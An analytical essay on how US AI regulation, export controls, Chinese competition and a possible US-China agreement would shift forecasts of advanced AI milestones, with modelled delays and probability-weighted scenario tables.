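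Assuming that foreign competition cancels any pause longer than the catch-up time would produce a badly wrong forecast in this case. But the US might not keep pausing after losing its lead because, as Gan points out, a country might be able to use a temporary lead before anyone reaches TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues expect the US to speed up again if Chinese dominance looks imminent, which is why they think domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so. If the US restarted in month 12, TED-AI would arrive only five months late. In this model, competition shortens the delay mainly by leading the US to abandon the pause.

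A slowdown puts the US lead at less risk than a halt. Diffusion disappears when the two countries are level, so a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research can't fall behind. Gan calculates that US companies could cut capability research to about 0.85% of their compute and still reach TED-AI first, in month 47. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The 5% limit from the previous section keeps the US ahead throughout, so foreign competition doesn't shorten the 15-month delay. However, the limit makes the lead more fragile, because if the US halted at the worst point, the follower could catch up in 4.5 months.

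### When the follower has more compute of its own

These results depend on the follower's own research being weak. In Gan's baseline, that research achieves only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. The table shows what happens if the follower starts as far behind as in the baseline but has more compute. The catch-up times are Gan's, and the arrival dates follow from Gan's equations.

| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader | First arrival with a 36-month US pause | Delay | First to arrive |
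|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months | US |
| 7% | 9.1 months | Month 37 | 19 months | Follower |
| 18% | 7.6 months | Month 31 | 13 months | Follower |
| 50% | 6 months | Month 24 | 6 months | Follower |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Month 20 | 2 months | Follower |

With equal compute, the follower cancels nearly all of the delay. With half the leader's compute, it cancels nearly three-quarters.

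The baseline of 1.7% looks low. In a November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander puts America's total compute at ten times China's. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach TED-AI in about month 35, so even a permanent US halt would delay the first TED-AI by only 17 months.

National compute totals may not be the right comparison either, because several companies share the US total. If the leading company had a quarter of that total and China pooled all its compute in one project, the Chinese project would have 40% of the leading company's compute and would arrive in about month 25.

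On the other hand, the model doesn't let a US that has fallen behind learn from China, which would help it catch up faster after restarting. The delay from a short pause also depends much less on the follower's compute. After a 12-month pause, the US reaches TED-AI in month 23 and is still first unless the follower has more than about half the leader's compute.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, it reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months. The open-weight lag is only a proxy for the national gap, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models come from elsewhere.

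Other estimates are vaguer. Kyle Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that China's best models trailed by "several months or more". In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months as American restrictions take effect.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7% for March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3% in October and calls it the lowest on record. The two figures presumably come from different measures, since 3% can't be a record low on a scale that showed 2.7% seven months earlier. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast the leading score rises. If the best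 US model's score rises by 3% every four months, a 3% gap is a four-month lead.

A lead of four to nine months is therefore reasonable for public models. If diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of twice the lead, or 8 to 18 months. For a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), though, the relevant lead is between each country's best unreleased models, and it could be different.

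### The argument that rivals make US rules futile

According to the futility argument, if the US slows down and China doesn't, the US gives up its lead and the world gets dangerous AI just as soon. Euronews doubts that China would agree to slow down now that it has nearly closed the gap with the US, and notes that China launched its own international AI body in July.

Lifland and colleagues reply that pacing AI development in the US slows China too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose answers they could use to train their own, a technique called distillation. China might also adopt similar limits for its own safety. They also argue that American companies can't currently keep determined state hackers out, so a race to superhuman AI might give China the same systems almost immediately. If the US used a slowdown to improve security, it could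 end up with a larger lead.

This reply works well in Gan's baseline, where the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and so loses most of its speed as it nears a halted leader. It works badly for a follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion, which advances just as fast whatever the US does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much China could achieve without American work to copy. The size of the current gap doesn't settle that, since China could be six months behind because it copies well or because it has plenty of compute.

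Alexander argues that most of the rules under discussion barely slow the US. He was writing about California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar proposed federal law. He guessed that their safety tests might cost $25 million for a training run costing tens of billions, or about a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. He added another 1% for future requirements such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

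He also equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, losing 2% of compute shortens the lead by three to six days. Astral Codex Ten considers whether the 2% estimate is ten times too low, but even a 20% loss would shorten the lead by only about one to two months.

This is a good answer for disclosure and testing duties, but it barely addresses the rules that would move a SAR date. Cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of a company's compute is a tenfold reduction, enough to offset a tenfold national compute advantage. Alexander accepts that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come later, and thinks the Chinese threat would then be a relevant objection. He expected this to happen around the time China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s, but the proposals for pacing came within a year.

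The foreign date also depends on whether China is trying to reach these milestones. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Gan assumes the follower races at full speed from the start, which would be too pessimistic if Chan is right. But a US pause might change China's priorities, since China would have a chance to take a lead it hadn't expected.

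### Chip exports as a policy input

Export controls change the follower's inputs, so they belong in a timeline model alongside domestic rules. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with direct sales of advanced chips. In the equations behind the table above, if the US pauses for three years, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute arrives in month 35, and one with half arrives in month 24. Allowing chip sales could therefore shorten the delay from a long US pause by 11 months. If the US doesn't pause, it arrives in month 18 with or without the sales, which change only the size of its lead.

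The rules have changed since these projections were made a year ago. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

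Direct sales to China also need a license, so legal chip sales depend on how many licenses the government grants. A forecaster should give those sales their own range, because the government could approve more of them without changing the rule.

The rule took effect on November 19, three days after the agency filed it for public inspection. Because export controls can take effect this quickly, they can have a large scenario weight even for a milestone in 2027, although an administration can withdraw them just as quickly.

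Early reports suggest the restrictions affect Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Its competitor Z.AI missed a planned November release of a large new model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

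How much a doubled release interval adds to Moonshot's lag depends on how much each release improves. If each release still comes equally close to the frontier, its newest model is on average six months old instead of three, which adds three months to its average lag. If each release brings only the usual improvement, Moonshot advances at half its old speed and falls another six months behind every year. The reports don't show which is more likely. Z.AI released a smaller model in late November that it says matches models three or four times the size, so better methods may make up for some of the missing compute.

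The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also describes tighter limits on both chips and distillation. Gan's model can be used to compare the two. The last column below follows from Gan's equations if the US halts at the Automated Coder and never restarts.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader | Follower reaches TED-AI alone |
|---|---|---|
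| None | 12 months | Month 48 |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | Month 53 |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | Month 74 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | Month 48 |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3, because diffusion supplies most of the early progress and slower growth takes time to matter. But slower growth delays the follower's arrival at TED-AI by 26 months, and weaker diffusion delays it by less than half a month, because the follower depends entirely on its own research once it has passed the halted leader. Preventing distillation and theft therefore protects the US lead more than restricting chips does, though chip restrictions are more effective at keeping the rest of the world from reaching TED-AI during a very long US halt.

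The comparison of catch-up times also depends on the size of the current lead. In the simple formula with a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months if the lead is six months. If the lead is eight months, cutting research adds about 0.8 months and cutting diffusion adds 0.4. If the lead is four months, cutting research adds 0.4 months and cutting diffusion adds about 0.8.

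Export controls might even make the first advanced AI arrive slightly sooner. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's advanced chips fell 7% between the end of October and late November. If American companies rent those chips for research, the controls speed up their work as well as lengthening their lead.

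Anthropic argues that American decisions about compute will largely determine whether China catches up by 2028. The company competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in the controls, but the table gives its view some support. The controls will probably become less effective over time. *Who is winning the AI race*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. That would matter little for a milestone in 2027 but a great deal for a US pause lasting into the 2030s.

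### An agreement with China

An agreement that binds both countries delays both the US and foreign dates, so neither country's delay depends on the other being slow. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, such an agreement postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a far longer delay than the group thinks the US could manage alone.

In the scenario, the two governments make their agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centers that each side can inspect. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of TED-AI and use AI at that level to work on safety before anyone builds superintelligence. The ten-year delay therefore applies to superintelligence, and TED-AI arrives about five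 years earlier.

The dates already look late, because the AI Futures Project published the scenario in July, before its forecasters shortened their timelines. They now think TED-AI may arrive before 2028, in which case an agreement in 2029 would come after it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centers is one to two years away, so an agreement in 2027 would have to start with cruder methods. Lifland and colleagues suggest that each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

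Even a working agreement would leave some chips unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms could shorten that time. One commenter on the project's announcement objects that the plan doesn't stop researchers from sharing discoveries, so somebody may find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the first commenter is right, counting chips will eventually not be enough to enforce the agreement.

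Gan identifies another weakness, which would exist even if inspectors found every chip. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, only 5.7. The capability gap is the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

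With less time, inspectors have to detect cheating sooner. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from being caught, which restarts the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Inspectors can work less intensively if they have 12 months to reach that chance than if they have six. Gan assumes that more intensive monitoring costs more, and that neither country will pay more for it than it gains from avoiding a race. On those assumptions, the agreement needs a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months and becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months.

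That figure depends heavily on invented inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, complying becomes more attractive and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the model's assumptions about how much each country values survival and control. A more robust result is that faster growth in compute always shortens the time available to respond.

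Selling chips to China now could also make a later agreement harder to keep. A follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement even at the start, unless monitoring costs less than Gan assumes.

Growing compute also makes the end of an agreement more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues call the unused compute "dry tinder" because companies could turn all of it to AI research at once. In Gan's model, a five-year pause at the Automated Coder shortens the takeoff that follows from 18 months to about one month. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this danger. Limiting new data centers would also reduce it and slow the loss of response time, but under the scenario, compute would keep expanding so that people can benefit from AI during the pause.

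The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* requires the agreement to last from 2029 to 2040. Among past arms control agreements, the START treaties between the US and Russia held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Astral Codex Ten's count. An agreement with a 10% chance of collapsing each year has about a 31% chance of lasting 11 years, and at 20% a year the chance falls to about 9%. Because an early collapse could remove most of the ten-year delay, a forecaster should simulate when the agreement ends and how much compute each country has by then.

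## Combining the scenarios into one forecast and testing whether policy matters

Once each scenario has a weight and a delay, a forecaster can combine them into one all-things-considered forecast. The chance of reaching a milestone by time t is

P(by t) = Σ wₛ × F(t − dₛ)

F(t) is the chance of reaching the milestone by time t without a slowdown, wₛ is the weight of scenario s, and dₛ is the delay that scenario causes. If a rule delays everything by four months, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of December equals the chance of reaching it by the end of August without the rule.

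Take three scenarios for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). There is an 80% chance that no new rule slows research. There is a 12% chance of a 60-day wait before companies can use new models for research, which delays TED-AI by about four months if Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence also applies to TED-AI. And there is an 8% chance of a law that cuts the research share to 5%, which delays it by 15 months in Gan's model. The mean delay is

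0.80 × 0 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.08 × 15 ≈ 1.7 months

The strict law accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 months, or about 70%, although it has the smallest weight. Doubling that weight would add more than a month to the mean, compared with half a month for doubling the weight of the 60-day wait. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the strict law.

These weights are illustrative. The earlier estimate for a limit on research with an 18-month lag was 7 to 28% for a milestone three years away and zero for a milestone one year away. The 8% weight is therefore low for a late TED-AI and too high for an early one.

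### How the dates move

This example applies the delays to an assumed forecast of when TED-AI would arrive without a slowdown. The chance of arrival is 20% in the first half of 2027, 30% in the second half of 2027, 20% in the first half of 2028, 10% in the second half of 2028, 10% in 2029, and 10% from 2030 to 2034, spread evenly within each period. The median is January 1, 2028, in line with the middle of the November forecasts.

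The chance of TED-AI before 2028 is then 0.80 × 50% + 0.12 × 30% + 0.08 × 0% = 43.6%. The 30% is the no-slowdown chance by September 1, 2027, four months before the deadline. The last term is zero because 15 months before the deadline is October 2026, which has already passed. The other entries below use the same method. In the last column, the strict law's weight rises to 30% and the weight of no new rule falls to 58%.

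| | No slowdown | Strict law at 8% | Strict law at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2028 | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| Chance before 2029 | 80% | 76% | 66% |
| Chance before 2030 | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Median | January 1, 2028 | End of February 2028 | Late June 2028 |
| 90th percentile | January 2030 | Late May 2030 | Mid-November 2030 |
| Mean delay | 0 | 1.7 months | 5 months |

Giving the strict law a probability of 8% moves the median by two months and the 90th percentile by nearly five. Raising that probability to 30% moves them by about six and ten months.

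Averaging the median dates from each scenario is quicker but can give badly wrong results. In the 8% case, this shortcut gives a delay of 1.7 months, close to the correct two months only by luck. If the strict law caused a ten-year delay instead of a 15-month one, the average of the medians would move to early November 2028, but the true median would stay at the end of February. Futures with the strict law contribute nothing to the total by that February date under either delay, so the length of the delay can't affect when the total reaches 50%.

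A forecast that gives only a median therefore omits most of a severe policy's effect. The ten-year version raises the mean delay from 1.7 months to 10 months, which matters to anyone planning for the 2030s.

### A strict law that starts late

The calculation so far applies the same weights to every future, which assumes the strict law could be in force before even an early TED-AI. Suppose the law can't start before July 2028. It would then affect only the 30% of futures in which TED-AI would have arrived after that date. For the law's weight to still average 8%, it must be about 27% in those futures and zero in the rest.

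The mean delay is still 1.7 months if the law causes its full 15-month delay whenever it applies. But the median moves by only three weeks, entirely because of the 60-day wait. The chance that TED-AI arrives after 2029 rises to 14%, compared with 12% when the law was equally likely in every future and 10% with no new rules. Most proposals in Congress look more like this version, so even if they are fairly likely to pass, they should barely change published medians that fall in 2027 or 2028.

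### Comparing policy with compute and competition

An average policy delay of 1.7 months looks small next to the 3 to 8 months that halving compute growth would add to a milestone about nine months away. But the comparison is unfair, because the compute figure assumes that the slowdown happens, while the policy figure is an average that includes an 80% chance of nothing. To compare them properly, each change needs both a delay and a chance:

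| Change | Delay if it happens | Illustrative chance | Contribution to the mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 4 months | 12% | 0.5 months |
| Research share cut to 5% | 15 months | 8% | 1.2 months |
| Research share cut to 5%, if likelier | 15 months | 30% | 4.5 months |
| Compute growth halves | 3–8 months | 20% | 0.6–1.6 months |
| US-China agreement | 5 years | 2% | 1.2 months |

On these numbers policy and compute matter about equally. Compute becomes more important for distant milestones, as in Whitfill and colleagues' seven-year delay.

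The agreement contributes as much to the mean as the research limit does, with a quarter of the weight. Lifland would use a US pause to negotiate such an agreement and, if China refused, resume development as slowly as the US could without losing. A forecaster who thinks a pause might go this way should split it into two scenarios, since an agreement would give a delay of years and a refusal perhaps a few months.

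Foreign competition can only shorten a delay caused by US policy. Suppose that, whatever the US did, a Chinese company would reach TED-AI six months after the no-slowdown US date. The strict law would then delay the first arrival by six months instead of 15, and the mean delay would fall from 1.7 months to about 1.0. If the strict law had a 30% probability, the mean would fall from 5.0 months to 2.3. If the US does nothing, the Chinese company does not change the date of first arrival. So it is inconsistent to argue both that US policy will hardly slow American companies and that foreign competition will greatly change the date by canceling the slowdown.

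Policy looks less important as a source of uncertainty. In the example, the standard deviation is about 19 months for the no-slowdown date and about 4 months for the policy delay. If the two are independent, policy accounts for about 5% of the total variance, or 11% if the strict law has a 30% probability. Policy's share is small partly because the example allows TED-AI to arrive as late as 2034. If better evidence reduced the standard deviation of the no-slowdown date to 6 months, policy's share would rise to about a third, even with no change in politics.

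### Errors in the models themselves

The models' errors have been much larger than a policy term of one or two months. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder (AC). He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, but also for possible shortages of training data. He extended the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

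Lifland did not give regulation as one of his main reasons. A supplement lists the smaller adjustments he considered, and until August the AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns. It would be a mistake to treat any particular part of his year and a half as an estimate of policy's effect.

Kokotajlo's adjustment was even less stable. In one version of the December post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he adds a year to everything in the model, which moves his AC median from 2029 to 2030. In another version with the same date, he keeps the model's median and only widens the range. The year he added by judgment is about seven times the mean policy delay in the example.

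Rebuilding the model had a larger effect than either adjustment. With Lifland's settings, the December model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the group's April 2025 model. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model mistakenly omitted diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI would help.

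The assumed shape of time-horizon growth matters about as much. In his December settings, Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. Switching to steady exponential growth moved his AC date five years later, to 2034, but only to 2030 with the faster recent doubling time of about four months.

Disagreement between methods is smaller now, but still large compared with the policy term. When Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in November, their methods gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread of about 16 months even though the same people used much the same evidence. For the policy term to average 16 months, it would need something like a law that was certain to pass and caused a longer delay than the strict law in the example.

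Model error justifies a wide forecast range, but it doesn't justify leaving policy out. The model could be wrong in either direction, while the rules in this example can only delay TED-AI. Omitting them biases the forecast toward earlier dates by a known amount, even if that amount is small compared with the model's uncertainty.

### What past forecasts got wrong

When the forecasters have allowed for unknown errors, they have mostly moved their dates later. In August 2026 Lifland again lengthened his AC timeline for this reason. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo slightly narrowed his forecast because the methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates.

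METR's report on Anthropic came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, the pace that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. One such event doesn't refute a model, since events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25. But if an alternative model had given that pace a 20% chance, the report would favor the alternative by five to one, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 83%.

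The three methods also had less independent support than their agreement suggested, because they all fed into the same model of how automation speeds up research and the same forecaster chose the settings. The group has since looked for the cause of the error but has not reached a firm conclusion. The February 2027 median comes from simulations filtered to match METR's figure, and it relies on a part of the model's range that its makers thought very unlikely in August.

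Forecasters outside the group made a similar mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress:

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
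| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The time horizon forecast was about eight months too slow, and the mathematics forecast was 28 years too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

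This doesn't mean that every AI forecast should be moved earlier. Todd's revenue forecast now looks too high, and he and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The largest forecasting errors were on mathematics and benchmarks, where progress can be much faster than in the work a SAR would have to do.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would begin in late 2027, and at 75% the AC would arrive in mid-2027, so the revision moved the date by several months. Todd adds that the scenario described its authors' single most likely path, which was earlier than their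 median, so it was likely to be somewhat too fast.

There is much less evidence on policy forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research and the rest covered effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. These questions test the no-slowdown part of a forecast well, but they provide little basis for judging an 8% weight on a research limit. The true weight could well be 2% or 25%, which would make the mean delay 0.8 or 4.2 months.

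### When policy matters little

For a SAR in 2027, the argument that federal policy matters little is mostly right. A law with an 18-month lag would take effect too late, approval rules would hardly affect internal research, and the no-slowdown forecast already includes the state disclosure laws. The president could act faster, but a 2% chance of an order that delayed a SAR by six months would mean an average delay of less than four days.

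The argument is much weaker for TED-AI, particularly if it arrives in 2029 or later, because that gives Congress time to pass a limit and an agency time to enforce it. With the delays used here, the mean delay would reach six months if the strict law had a weight of about 37%. The evidence doesn't yet support a weight that high, but a serious incident could quickly change that. For an agreement with China that causes a five-year delay, only a 10% chance is enough to add six months to the mean.

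The argument also fails as advice to Congress, because a low weight means only that Congress probably won't pass a strict law. A legislator deciding how to vote should use the full 15 months, minus any reduction from foreign competition.

How much policy appears to matter also depends on what counts as federal policy. Compute supply and chip exports are treated as separate from it in the argument, yet the Commerce Department decides which chips need an export license, and federal agencies influence how quickly companies can build and power data centers. In the previous section, allowing direct chip sales to China shortened the delay from a three-year US pause by 11 months. A forecaster who counts that change as "foreign competition" will find a smaller role for policy than one who counts it as "policy", even though they agree about everything that would happen.

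Energy policy can also bring the date forward. Suppose a company plans to quadruple its compute in a year, and faster grid connections let it add a quarter more compute than planned. It gains about 1.5 months by the earlier formula for compute shortfalls. If this gain and a 1.5-month delay from some other federal rule were equally likely, the average effect of policy would be zero, even though federal policy moved the date in both cases. So the average is a poor measure of whether policy matters when some rules speed AI up and others slow it down.

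### Checks before publishing

The most likely mistake in a combined forecast is to count the same slowdown twice. A forecaster might move the median later for "unknown unknowns", with regulation vaguely in mind, and then add a policy scenario. A data center moratorium can be counted both as a policy delay and as slower compute growth. If Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait slows its progress in 2027, the new data will already reflect the delay, so a forecaster who refits the model to them should not add it again.

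Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter, but the result depends on what stays fixed. When Gan doubled the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months, the longest pause the US could take before a follower overtook it hardly changed, going from 12.0 months to 11.9. This result was largely guaranteed because Gan also reset the follower's rate of copying so that it would still need 12 months to catch a halted leader.

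An input can also affect the takeoff indirectly, by changing when it starts. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader noticed that making time horizon growth harder lengthened the takeoff, although that setting was supposed to matter only before the AC. Another commenter changed a different setting to reach nearly the same AC date, and the takeoff again lasted four years and two months. The likely explanation was that compute grows more slowly in later years, so a takeoff that starts later is slower. A policy that delays the AC could lengthen the takeoff in the same way. Adding a fixed number of months to every milestone would then understate the policy's effect on when TED-AI arrives.

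Every delay should be published with the name of the milestone it applies to, because the same waiting period delays TED-AI about twice as long as it delays a SAR. "AGI" is too vague, since the AI Futures Project used it for a group of milestones in December 2025 but for TED-AI alone in its August 2026 charts.

Forecasters should publish the weights and delays separately, next to the no-slowdown forecast, so that readers can substitute their own. This also makes the forecast easier to score. If a forecaster publishes only a 44% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and TED-AI doesn't arrive by then, readers can't tell whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the politics. If the weights are published too, readers can at least compare them with which laws passed.

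Finally, a forecast needs a date for its next revision. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned in April to update theirs every quarter, and the November update came 86 days after the August one. Quarterly updates may still be too slow for the weights, because a change in the no-slowdown date can suddenly reduce a law's weight to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that forecasts are useful partly because they help governments decide when to revisit policies that depend on a particular timeline. Forecasters likewise need to revisit the weights when policy changes. A forecaster publishing in December 2026 might schedule the first revision for January, when the new Congress convenes, and commit to an earlier one if a frontier AI bill passes either chamber or the no-slowdown median moves by more than three months.
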